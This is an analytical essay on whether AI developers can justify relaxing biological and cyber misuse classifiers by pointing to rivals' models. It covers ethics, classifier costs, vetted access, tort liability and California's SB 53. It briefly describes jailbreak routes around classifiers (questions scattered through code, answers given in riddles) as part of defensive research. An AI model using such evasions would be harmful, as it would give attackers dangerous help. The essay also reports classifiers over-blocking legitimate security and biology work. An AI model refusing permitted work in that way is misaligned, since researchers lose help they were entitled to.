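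No single company has the information to track how these relaxations add up. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers do not share a baseline, and warn that this could hide a rise in total risk and create a false sense of safety. They list measuring accumulated risk across the industry as an open problem. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its marginal contribution is small. This would make the total more visible but would not limit it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which kind of baseline they use and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

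In defense of moving baselines, the Frontier Model Forum argues that a standard fixed in, say, 2023 could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that developers may be unable to sustain it without common rules. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment became much cheaper, for example, the danger would rise even if no company had relaxed its safeguards.

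GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports another objection to rigid commitments. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, concluding that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to reach that conclusion. A strict rule could therefore make the total risk harder to see.

These are good arguments against requiring one company to stop development whatever its rivals do, but weaker arguments for relaxing a classifier it already runs. The Forum suggests a compromise in which developers promise to be at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to check. Sharing information would help, but the promise would not prevent a gradual decline, because the baseline itself can fall, as it does to 25 percent in the example.

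### How a company affects its own baseline

A company's earlier decisions may have influenced how careful a rival is and how much the rival's model can do. Yet when the company cites that model to justify relaxing its own safeguards, it usually treats the model as something it had no influence over.

Companies borrow from one another's policies. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic considered loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. It adopted the broader footnote in October 2024. Google DeepMind added language about rivals in February 2025, and OpenAI did so in April. Anthropic has said it wanted to offer an example for other companies' frameworks, and OpenAI acknowledges that parts of its framework parallel Anthropic's policy or draw on Meta's. This doesn't prove that OpenAI took its clause on rivals from Anthropic, but it does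 show that a leading company has to expect others to read and reuse what it writes.

This influence can also help reverse a trend. Williams and colleagues note that Google DeepMind removed one sentence about rivals in September 2025, though it kept other comparisons with them, and Anthropic dropped its footnote in the 2026 rewrite.

One company's relaxation can also give others a justification they did not have before. Suppose a small developer releases an unguarded model that is well behind the frontier. Company A wrongly judges this model to be equal to its own and relaxes its safeguards. Company B, whose model is as capable as A's, could not honestly have claimed that the small developer's model gave the same help as its own. Because of A's mistake, B can now truthfully make that claim about A's model.

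Relaxing a safeguard influences rivals most directly through training. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. Anthropic has caught one company copying the abilities of a recent model this way. A classifier that blocks dangerous answers also keeps them out of a rival's training data. If a company relaxes its classifier, a rival can collect those answers, train on them and release the weights. The company might then cite the rival's model as proof that its safeguard no longer matters.

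In the previous section's example, attackers succeeded 2 percent of the time with the company's model, 1.5 percent with the rival's and 0.5 percent with neither. Suppose the rival's figure had been 1 percent until its developer trained the model on answers that an earlier relaxation had allowed. The share of the added harm that would have happened anyway would then have risen from 23 to 47 percent. The next relaxation would look safer in this calculation because the previous one had improved the rival's model.

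Classifiers cannot prevent all of this. A rival can learn much general biology from harmless answers, and it can improve through its own research, so a company should not assume that it created the whole baseline. But when it measures the effect of a series of relaxations, it should compare the result with a world in which it made none of them and its rivals lacked whatever they gained from them.

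### Who bears the added risk

The company and its investors gain from keeping customers, and the customers gain from having fewer requests blocked. Most of the people an attack might kill are neither investors nor customers, and nobody asked them whether they accepted the risk.

Each person's share of the risk can be too small to notice. In the earlier example, one relaxation added 280 expected deaths a year if each successful attack killed 1,000 people. Spread evenly over 8 billion people, that is about one chance in 29 million per person a year. No one has much reason to fight the decision, and most people will never hear of it, while the company can see the extra revenue in its accounts.

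A relaxation may still benefit people outside the company, for example by letting university biologists develop a vaccine sooner, and such benefits should be counted. The company's market share does not in itself benefit outsiders. A company can argue that its success gives it influence over safety, as Anthropic does when it explains why it will not promise to pause alone, but it should then be able to say what that influence achieves, such as which rivals have improved their safeguards because of it.

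In some industries, regulators protect outsiders with absolute limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite Britain's nuclear industry, where a risk of death per plant each year is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An operator cannot justify exceeding the limit by pointing to another plant that already does. These limits do not completely solve the cumulative problem, because the total risk still grows when companies build more plants.

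AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which do not limit how likely a disaster is allowed to be. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers cannot decide alone what balance of risks and benefits is acceptable, and that the decision needs public discussion.

### The no-difference argument in ethics

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether an act is excusable because it changes nothing. In "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (1975), Jonathan Glover imagines a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. A hundred bandits arrive, and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice what any one bandit took, but the villagers all go hungry again. Glover held that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of every villager's loss.

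This reasoning applies well when a relaxation adds a little risk for billions of people, but less well when it adds none because the attacker could have carried out the attack with a rival's model.

Derek Parfit addressed that harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. If each gunman is judged only by the difference he made, both are innocent, because the other's shot would have killed the victim anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He limited the set to the acts of the smallest group that would have prevented the harm if all its members had acted differently. Two companies that each offer attackers an unguarded model could form such a group, but a company whose model was useless for the attack could not be part of it.

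Shelly Kagan, in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011), looked for an answer that depends only on expected consequences. Suppose a shop orders 25 more chickens each time it has sold 25. Only one purchase in 25 triggers an order, but a buyer who does not know whether theirs will trigger one should expect to cause, on average, the production of one chicken. Similarly, most relaxations may lead to no attack, but a company cannot know in advance that its own will be harmless.

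Julia Nefsky replied that this average does not always hold, because someone may have good reason to think they are nowhere near the trigger, and some collective harms may have no trigger at all. She later argued that an act can help without making a difference, as long as the good outcome might fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. On this view, one developer's safeguard can help prevent an attack while it is uncertain whether enough other developers will keep theirs.

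The dispute is unresolved, and someone who cares only about expected consequences can reject Parfit's conclusion. But they would still have to count the relaxation's effects on rivals' policies and training data, so a company cannot claim that its relaxation makes no difference merely because attackers can already use another model.

### When a lone safeguard protects nobody

The relaxing company's best answer is that potential victims need protection, and a safeguard that only sends attackers to another company's model doesn't protect them. If every attacker the company worries about already had a private copy of an equally useful open-weight model and would switch to it at once, the company's classifier would stop no attacks but would still slow down vaccine researchers.

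The philosophical objections are also weaker in this case. Nobody can recall the rival's weights, so companies could not deny attackers that help even if they all acted together. Nefsky's condition would not apply either, because the outcome would no longer depend on how many developers kept their safeguards. A company might still refuse on principle to assist a killer, but it would owe an explanation to the scientists whose work it obstructs by refusing.

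This answer is much weaker when the rival hosts its model and could add a classifier next month. In that case, a company that keeps its own safeguard preserves the chance that every capable model will be protected, and avoids setting an example that the next company could cite. Even when rivals release open-weight models, the answer applies only to the company's older models that those rivals have matched.

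## What relaxing would save and other ways to save it

A safeguard that stops few attacks may still be worth keeping if it places almost no burden on the company, so the case for relaxing one depends on how much the company would save. Safeguards use computing power and engineers' time, delay launches, block legitimate work and drive some customers to rivals. Developers have published good figures for computing and refusals, but very few for engineers' time, delays or lost customers.

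### The falling price of a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system that Anthropic's policy now treats as the minimum for biological and chemical safeguards. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics, and had a model generate example conversations of both kinds. They trained an input classifier and an output classifier on these examples. To cover a new danger, the team edits the list and retrains the classifiers.

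The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. They also refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests, about one in 260. In automated tests with unfamiliar jailbreaks, the model refused more than 95 percent of attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14 percent without them.

Anthropic's most impressive test with people used an earlier prototype. The company invited 405 participants, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and estimated that they spent more than 3,000 hours looking for one. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused far more requests than the later version. In early 2025, then, Anthropic had evidence that one version strongly resisted human attackers and that a different version had tolerable drawbacks.

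A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two ways around the older design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through pieces of computer code, or have the model answer in riddles that a classifier could not interpret from the reply alone. A classifier that checked the prompt and reply together was harder to evade but used 50 percent more computing power.

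The researchers then reduced the compute needed by running a lightweight check on everything and sending only suspicious conversations to the more compute-intensive classifier. In the final version, the lightweight check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on internal activity that the main model has already produced. It sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier.

| System | Computing used, older design = 100 | Serious flaws found per million attack queries | Ordinary requests refused |
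|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies (older design) | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the older design added about 24 percent to the computing needed to run a model, the newest would add less than 1 percent. This estimate is rough because the two teams protected different models, but it suggests that a company would save very little computing by switching such a classifier off.

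The evidence that the newest system is also more robust is weaker than the table suggests. Testers found one serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four on average, with roughly a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. Expert testers outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

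Some monitoring still takes a lot of compute. OpenAI reported a "significant compute cost" for checking GPT-6 Astra whenever the model uses tools, but gave no figure. Those checks look for misbehavior by the model itself, so OpenAI would need them even if it relaxed its safeguards against misuse.

### Engineering time and delay

Cunningham and colleagues' paper lists 29 authors, all at Anthropic, which gives some idea of the effort involved, though many probably spent only part of their time on it. A company also needs people to connect classifiers to its products, keep them working as the products change, answer complaints, decide who gets exemptions and make sure resellers of the model apply the same rules.

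Relaxing a safeguard would save only part of this. The company cannot recover the time it has already spent on research, and if it keeps its classifiers for other subjects, it still needs most of the same systems and staff.

Delay can be a larger disadvantage. Anthropic estimated that waiting for much better biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. It avoided that delay by launching with a broad classifier, but this shifted the burden to biologists.

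Weak safeguards can delay sales too. A jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls in June 2026, and Anthropic suspended access to the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. A fair estimate of what a weaker safeguard saves has to include the chance of an interruption like this.

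### The work that safeguards block

When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards diverted some requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to Anthropic. That rate could be far higher than in Cunningham and colleagues' tests. If each request has a 0.05 percent chance of triggering a classifier, a session of 20 requests has about a 1 percent chance of triggering it at least once.

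The older classifiers screened for a narrow set of questions about weapons. Fable 5's classifiers covered most of biology and chemistry and much of cybersecurity, because Anthropic feared that well-funded attackers could misuse ordinary-looking research and that the model had become better at real scientific work. So most of the added burden on users probably came from this wider coverage.

The interruptions also fell unevenly. The average was under 5 percent, but a security analyst might see one every day and someone planning a holiday might never see one. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine incident response and forensic tasks to the weaker model. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reported that Matt Suiche, a security veteran, found that even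 a request for secure code triggered the safeguards. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the system switched models when a reporter asked how misinformation about cancer spreads online.

Not all the critics wanted weaker protection. Suiche thought it better to start with strict limits and loosen them later than to start too loose, according to cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026).

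Anthropic reported that its own protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Most outside scientists had only Fable 5, with biology restricted, so they lost access to this valuable help. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledged that the company's most capable model still blocked life science research and called an access program for scientists one of the company's highest priorities.

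### Whether customers left

There is little public evidence that these restrictions drove customers to less guarded models. The most direct evidence is a comment by Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests among AI models, who said that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). But users who want to rely less on a model may still use it, and a routing company does more business when customers use several models.

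When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it said it was responding to customer feedback about price and data retention as well as safeguards. The release made the safeguards less intrusive and also cut the cost of typical work by about 25 percent. If sales rose afterward, Anthropic would have trouble telling how much each change had contributed.

The June suspension of Fable 5 suggests that security teams will turn to an open-weight model when they lose access to a better one. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reported that about 100 security leaders argued that losing Fable 5 disarmed defenders while GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, filled the gap. But those teams had lost Fable 5 altogether because of a government ban, and a user whose request goes to a weaker Claude model has much less reason to switch.

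A company could measure the loss more directly by comparing cancellations among customers who often trigger the safeguards with cancellations among similar customers who rarely do. It could then ask those who left which model they chose. Without these figures, a sales team's estimate of lost revenue may include customers who left over price or quality.

### Whether the protection is worth the cost

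An Anthropic employee who led the 2026 rewrite of the company's policy argues that developers should reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of business cost. By this standard, a cheap measure that prevents a little harm can be better than an expensive one that prevents more, because the company can use the difference elsewhere.

The employee is unsure whether Anthropic's work on resisting jailbreaks was worth the effort. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 standard, stricter protections for models that might help novices make biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, but it could not make a good enough case that the risk was low. The protections also covered only a few subjects, and moderate protection across many might have prevented more harm. Burdensome rules can lead staff to follow a policy's wording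 while neglecting its purpose, and can turn people against safety work in general.

But the employee credits the policy with a level of protection that Anthropic would not otherwise have reached, and expects the experience to help against larger dangers.

An invented calculation shows why the question is hard to settle. In the earlier example of 100 attackers a year, relaxing the safeguard added 280 expected deaths. If keeping it costs $50 million a year, including lost sales, the company pays about $180,000 for each death it prevents, which would be a bargain. If only one serious attacker a year tries the model, the cost rises to about $18 million per death prevented, and the same money might save more lives if spent on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

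But the company would actually have to spend the money that way. If it used the savings to lower prices or raise profits, it would be risking lives for revenue. An honest calculation would also count the harm from blocked research, since delaying a medicine can cause deaths too.

This is the best argument against strict safeguards, and it does not depend on what rivals do. But it supports relaxing a safeguard only if the company has no better way to reduce the safeguard's drawbacks. Developers have already found several better ways to reduce blocked work, which is probably the largest drawback.

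### Blocking fewer harmless requests

The simplest remedy is a more precise classifier, like the one that replaced Fable 5's original biology filter in August. With Fable 5.1, programmers using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, could expect about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session.

That improvement came partly from greater precision and partly from allowing searches for software vulnerabilities, which help defenders but can also help attackers. Penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system) stayed restricted.

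Better training can reduce mistakes as well. OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones. The company tested the model on deliberately difficult conversations and without its outside classifiers, so the results do not show how often ordinary users get a refusal. Still, they are evidence that a developer can make a model more useful without making it less safe.

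Safeguards are harder to make precise when models work as agents. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that the cybersecurity checks on Claude Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model, cover files, search results and connected tools as well as the user's request. An agent doing harmless work could therefore trigger a check by opening a file about malware.

Some dual-use requests cannot be identified as harmless or harmful from their text alone, so the developer also has to know something about the person asking.

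### Giving vetted users more access

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. The general public gets Claude Fable, with the full safeguards, and vetted organizations get Claude Mythos, with looser ones suited to their work. Anthropic originally planned to give security organizations the model without its cyber safeguards, and approved biologists the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards. The biologists' version would keep the cyber safeguards, so a biologist's stolen account would be of little use to a hacker.

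Besides Daybreak Blue, OpenAI has a program called Trusted Access for Cyber, which opens more of its models' abilities to approved security professionals.

Trusted access can recover most of the benefit of relaxing a safeguard at much lower risk. In the earlier example, the relaxation let 35 more attackers through and added 0.28 expected successes a year. Suppose vetting instead restores 80 percent of the blocked legitimate work but mistakenly admits two attackers whom the classifier would have stopped. With the same average effect per attacker, they would add only 0.016 expected successes a year. The figure could be higher, because attackers who can deceive the vetting staff may be unusually capable.

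The biological cases in Anthropic's threat report show why vetting is difficult. Many of the people involved were working scientists, so checking for a university post and a publication record would not have screened them out. A good vetting program also has to consider what the research is for, who will supervise it and who else can use the account.

The larger problem so far has been delay. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it expected to admit some biologists within weeks. At the start of September, it had enrolled its first participants but had not opened the program to scientists generally, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organizations. By November, Anthropic was inviting life scientists and security teams to apply for Mythos 5.2. A researcher who needed help in July could reasonably have used a rival's model instead.

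Monitoring creates a different problem for business customers because the developer has to keep their data. Anthropic began by storing all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. With help from more than 100 customers, it later designed a system that runs automated checks on data in the customer's own cloud storage. By default, the customer's staff carry out any human review. This protects trade secrets, but it could fail if the person misusing the model also reviews the alerts.

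### Weaker answers and stricter refusals

People without trusted access can still get an answer from a weaker model. They lose less this way than they would from a refusal, especially when the weaker model is good. Biology questions sent to Fable 5 at first went to Claude Opus 4.8, and later to Claude Opus 5 instead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes Opus 5 as close to Fable 5's general intelligence at half the price.

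But a better substitute also gives more help to an attacker. On a protein design test, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 percent without safeguards and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent. A protein designer sent from Mythos 5.2 to Opus 5.5 would lose little, but so would someone designing a toxin if Opus 5.5 had no safeguards of its own. The gap was wider on a cybersecurity test, where Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 percent. A company that uses this method should repeat its risk assessment whenever it upgrades the weaker model.

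Astra's adjustable refusals apply tighter limits to users whom OpenAI has flagged as high risk and keep the normal limits for everyone else. For example, someone who had repeatedly asked for help breaking into hospitals would lose access to related subjects, but a security firm with a clean record could continue its work.

This method works only after OpenAI has noticed something suspicious, so it offers little protection against an attacker who opens a new account or hides the purpose of each request. It also makes mistakes more harmful, because a malware researcher whom OpenAI wrongly flags could lose much of the model's value. Users therefore need a quick way to appeal. Adjustable refusals are useful alongside a classifier that covers all users, but they are a poor replacement for it.

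### The losses that remain

When a company loses a customer because its classifier mistook secure programming for hacking, a more accurate classifier can win that customer back without helping attackers. The classifier may be working as intended, though, when a legitimate virologist leaves because the company restricts virology. The safeguard itself causes that loss, but trusted access can recover it if the virologist qualifies and is approved soon enough.

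Anthropic's benchmark results give some idea of how much an ordinary user loses to the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9 percent. The safeguards lowered the score by about five points, but Fable 5.1 still finished well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 37.3 percent. On a test of scientific research tasks in November, the difference between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 was only 0.7 points. These averages are a poor guide to what a virologist loses, which may be nearly all of the model's value, but they suggest that most customers would notice a better rival model before they noticed the safeguards.

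Even with precise classifiers and fast vetting, the company will lose some customers. A student may have no institution to vouch for them, a small company may not want to explain its research, and some customers will not accept any monitoring. Relaxing the safeguard for everyone would win some of them back, but these are the customers who are hardest to tell apart from attackers.

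## Legal liability, regulation and reputation

A company that relaxes a safeguard to keep its customers may later face lawsuits, government penalties or a loss of trust. In court, it would naturally argue that the attacker could have got the same help from a rival. No US court appears to have decided whether that defense works, or even whether the developer of a general-purpose AI model is liable when a criminal uses the model to cause a catastrophe. The early lawsuits mostly concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or reinforced a user's delusions.

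Any answer therefore has to come from general tort law, which lets people sue those who wrongfully harmed them. Judges in each state have developed this law case by case. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The victims of an attack would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injuries. They would also have to answer the objection that a criminal, not the developer, carried out the attack.

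### Whether the developer owes a duty

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that American judges often follow, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must ordinarily take reasonable care. This duty extends to strangers, so victims of AI misuse would not need to be the developer's customers.

Judges make exceptions when a duty would burden ordinary business. Car dealers, for example, need not check that customers have valid licenses. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and doubts that the developer should have to pay merely for releasing it. Courts may need to limit the duty in such cases, or developers will hold back useful abilities. Some people in the industry seem to think developers should never be liable for misuse, which Ramakrishnan calls indefensible.

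A company that relaxed a biological safeguard would have trouble claiming such an exception, because its own policy classifies the help that the safeguard blocks as dangerous. If the company confirmed that a rival's model met the conditions of OpenAI's clause, it would also create a record that it understood the danger. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that developers' own warnings about misuse make it easier to argue that misuse was foreseeable.

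### What counts as reasonable care

In March 1928 the tugboats Montrose and T.J. Hooper lost coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the crews missed weather warnings that led other tugs to seek shelter. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York still held the tugs' owner liable. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

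In The T.J. Hooper (1932), a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for not equipping its tugs with working radios, even though most tugboat companies didn't supply them. The ruling would hurt a developer whose only defense was that other companies sold models without biological classifiers. The newest classifiers add perhaps 1 percent to computing costs, so they look much like the radios, which were also inexpensive.

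Common practice still counts as evidence. Under the *Restatement*, a jury may treat following it as a sign of care, and departing from it in a way that adds risk as a sign of negligence. The two sides might disagree about whose practice is relevant, with the developer pointing to open-weight models with few safeguards and the victims to OpenAI and Anthropic, which both run biological classifiers. In a primer for RAND, a research institute, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) warn that developers without industry-leading safeguards increase their exposure to liability. A frontier company would probably be compared with its most careful peers.

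The rival's model matters more when a court considers how much harm the safeguard would have prevented. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand described negligence as failing to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. If attackers blocked by a classifier would switch to the rival's model, the classifier prevents little harm, and reasonable care may not require it.

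In the invented example from the earlier sections, the result of this test depends on the number of serious attackers. With 100 a year, keeping the safeguard costs $50 million and prevents 280 expected deaths. Preventing those deaths is worth about $3.6 billion at about $13 million per life, which is close to a figure the US Department of Transportation has used. Relaxing the safeguard would therefore be plainly careless. With only one attacker a year, the safeguard prevents 2.8 expected deaths. Preventing them is worth about $36 million, so relaxing the safeguard could be reasonable.

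Juries seldom weigh costs against harms numerically. Under California's standard instruction, they consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted, and they might react badly to a memo that compared lost revenue with deaths.

### How the company's own safeguards become evidence

The classifier the company removed could be some of the victims' best evidence. It would show that the company knew about the danger, that protection was technically possible, and roughly what it cost. A company that had never built one could dispute those points.

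The old classifier could matter even more if courts treat AI models as products. The law on this is unsettled, although a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in 2025. In many states, people who claim a product's design was defective have to show that the manufacturer could reasonably have used a safer design. The previous version of the service, with the old classifier, would be an obvious example.

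The company would reply that its old policy went beyond what the law required. Courts generally let juries consider a company's internal rules without treating them as the legal standard, partly because companies would otherwise have a reason to write weak ones. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, victims cannot use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent. This rule would help a company that restored its classifier after an attack, but it would not keep the jury from hearing that the company had removed the classifier beforehand.

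A company's risk analysis could help either side in a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers, because the records might show that they ignored a known risk. Ignoring a known risk can lead to punitive damages, which courts add to victims' compensation as punishment. A thorough comparison with a rival's model would support the company if it showed that attackers could easily switch to that model, but it would be very damaging if it showed a large gap between the models and managers relaxed the safeguard anyway.

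### Whether the relaxation caused the harm

Under the *Restatement*, conduct is a cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The victims have to show this for the careless part of the conduct. They would have to show that the attack would have failed, or never happened, if the company had kept its old safeguard. Showing that the attacker used the company's model would not be enough.

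The rival's model could provide a real defense against liability for misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a plausible lawsuit over a criminal's use of an AI system to build a destructive computer worm. They assume that the criminal could not have built the worm without the system, or if the system had had reasonably effective safeguards. If another company offers an equally good model, the victims can no longer assume this.

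The law makes an exception for cases where more than one cause was enough to produce the harm. If two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, merge and burn it down, the *Restatement* treats both as causes, since otherwise each person who started a fire could blame the other. The exception covers only causes that actually operated, so it could apply if an attacker used complete instructions from both the company's model and the rival's, but not if the attacker used only the company's.

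It can help the company when the exception does not apply. In the case of the two fires, the exception takes away the defense that the house would have burned anyway. Without it, the ordinary test applies, and the company can argue that the attacker would have switched to a rival.

| What happened | Whether the company can argue that the harm would have occurred anyway |
|---|---|
| The attacker used both models, and either would have been enough | No, because both count as causes |
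| The attacker needed help from both models | No, because the attack depended on each |
| The attacker used the company's model but would otherwise have used the rival's to do the same harm at the same time | Possibly, though no court appears to have decided such a case |
| The attacker would have switched, but attacked later or hit different people | Only weakly, because these victims would have escaped the harm or suffered it later |
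| The attacker would have given up | No |

Even if a developer caused the harm, it might owe less if the attacker would otherwise have used a rival's model. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas and Electric* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed an electric wire and died from the shock. New Hampshire's highest court reasoned that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the electric company had shortened his life by only moments, and the damages should reflect that. A developer could make a similar argument about an attacker who was certain to switch models. But the boy was already falling, whereas an attacker who had never opened the rival's model might not have found it or managed to use it.

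Victims normally have to show a more than 50 percent chance that the defendant caused their harm, so a small change in the substitution rate could decide every case. In the earlier example, people who got through the relaxed safeguard accounted for 0.80 expected successful attacks a year, and the relaxation had added 0.28 of them. If anyone who could have succeeded without the company's model could also have succeeded with it, 35 percent of the successful attacks that used the model would not have happened under the old safeguard. On those figures alone, every victim would lose, even though the relaxation caused about a third of the attacks. If only 20 percent of blocked attackers would have switched, the share would rise to 57 percent and every victim would win.

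The threshold in this example is a substitution rate of about 36 percent. In practice, a court would also want evidence about the particular attacker, such as whether he had an account with the rival or had switched models before.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors stricter liability, has argued that the opacity of AI models will make causation hard to prove. Ramakrishnan responds that courts often accept weaker proof when the evidence of negligence is strong. For example, when a company fails to warn people about a danger, courts often presume that those people would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court went further and said a jury could find that negligence had caused an accident if the act was negligent because it made that kind of accident more likely.

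A biological attack that followed the removal of a biological safeguard would fit this reasoning well, but the company could try to rebut it with evidence that the attacker had been getting similar help from a rival.

### When a criminal carries out the attack

An attacker's crime may not relieve a developer of responsibility. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend in which misuse by someone else relieves a defendant of responsibility only if it was unforeseeable. Under the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a crime does not let someone escape liability if the likelihood of that crime is what made their conduct negligent. This rule closely fits misuse safeguards, because a company builds a weapons classifier expecting that someone may try to build a weapon.

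Florida's supreme court similarly recognized in *United States v. Stevens* (2008) that whoever keeps anthrax bacteria has a duty to guard against someone stealing them and using them to kill.

But a model that a company sells to the public may be closer to a gun than to a stolen laboratory sample. Some courts have protected gun makers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such lawsuits would be socially undesirable or hard to manage. States have differed widely in how they treat gun makers, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect they could disagree about AI too. Relaxing the same safeguard might therefore expose a developer to liability in one state but not in another.

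### Strict liability and its limits

Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that the two main weaknesses in current law are that victims have to prove negligence and can seldom get punitive damages. Weil would apply strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Following the industry's usual practice would then be no defense, but the company could still deny that its model had made a difference.

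Rivals could also help a developer avoid the form of strict liability that courts reserve for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. The *Restatement (Third)* excludes activities in common use from this category. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers, which would make it harder to call them abnormal. Very few organizations can afford to train a frontier model today, so this argument may become stronger with time. It would not help against a negligence claim.

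No form of liability can make a company pay more than it has. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. At $10 million per death, the damages would be $10 trillion. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives a company too little reason to keep a safeguard against a disaster on that scale.

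Amodei, whose company Anthropic would be a likely defendant, does not want AI legislation to weaken tort liability. In a passage Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obey AI legislation. He also thinks liability is not enough without regulation, and would let states go further than federal law in most areas. His standard is based on fault, so it would be easier on Anthropic than Weil's. It also leaves open how far a rival's carelessness should count in deciding what care was reasonable.

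### What California's law allows

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, comes closest to settling in statute whether a developer can excuse a risk because a rival's model already poses it. The act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk partly by whether a model would "materially contribute" to mass casualties or enormous property damage, for instance by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The definition excludes risk from information already available in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model".

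The act defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data and designed for general use, which includes Claude, ChatGPT and Kimi K3. A developer can therefore discount instructions available on a public website, but not those available only from a rival's foundation model. A California Legislature analysis lists the exemption for public information among late amendments that mostly narrowed the bill, including one that removed independent audits, but legislators did not extend the exemption to what other companies' models provide.

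Some cases are less clear. A specialized biology model might not be a foundation model, so a company could argue that its answers count as another source. The same question could arise if someone posts a rival's answers on a public website. No court appears to have ruled on either point.

The exclusion covers only information, so it would not apply if an AI agent carried out an attack. But the act treats cyberattacks differently from weapons. It covers cyberattacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight, which may leave out many that a person directs with a model's help.

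SB 53 requires a company that materially modifies its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but does not require it to announce the change in advance. A company could therefore amend its framework and relax a safeguard on the same day, then publish its justification four weeks later.

A company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified model. But switching off a classifier might not trigger a new report, because the classifier is separate from the model and each company's framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial.

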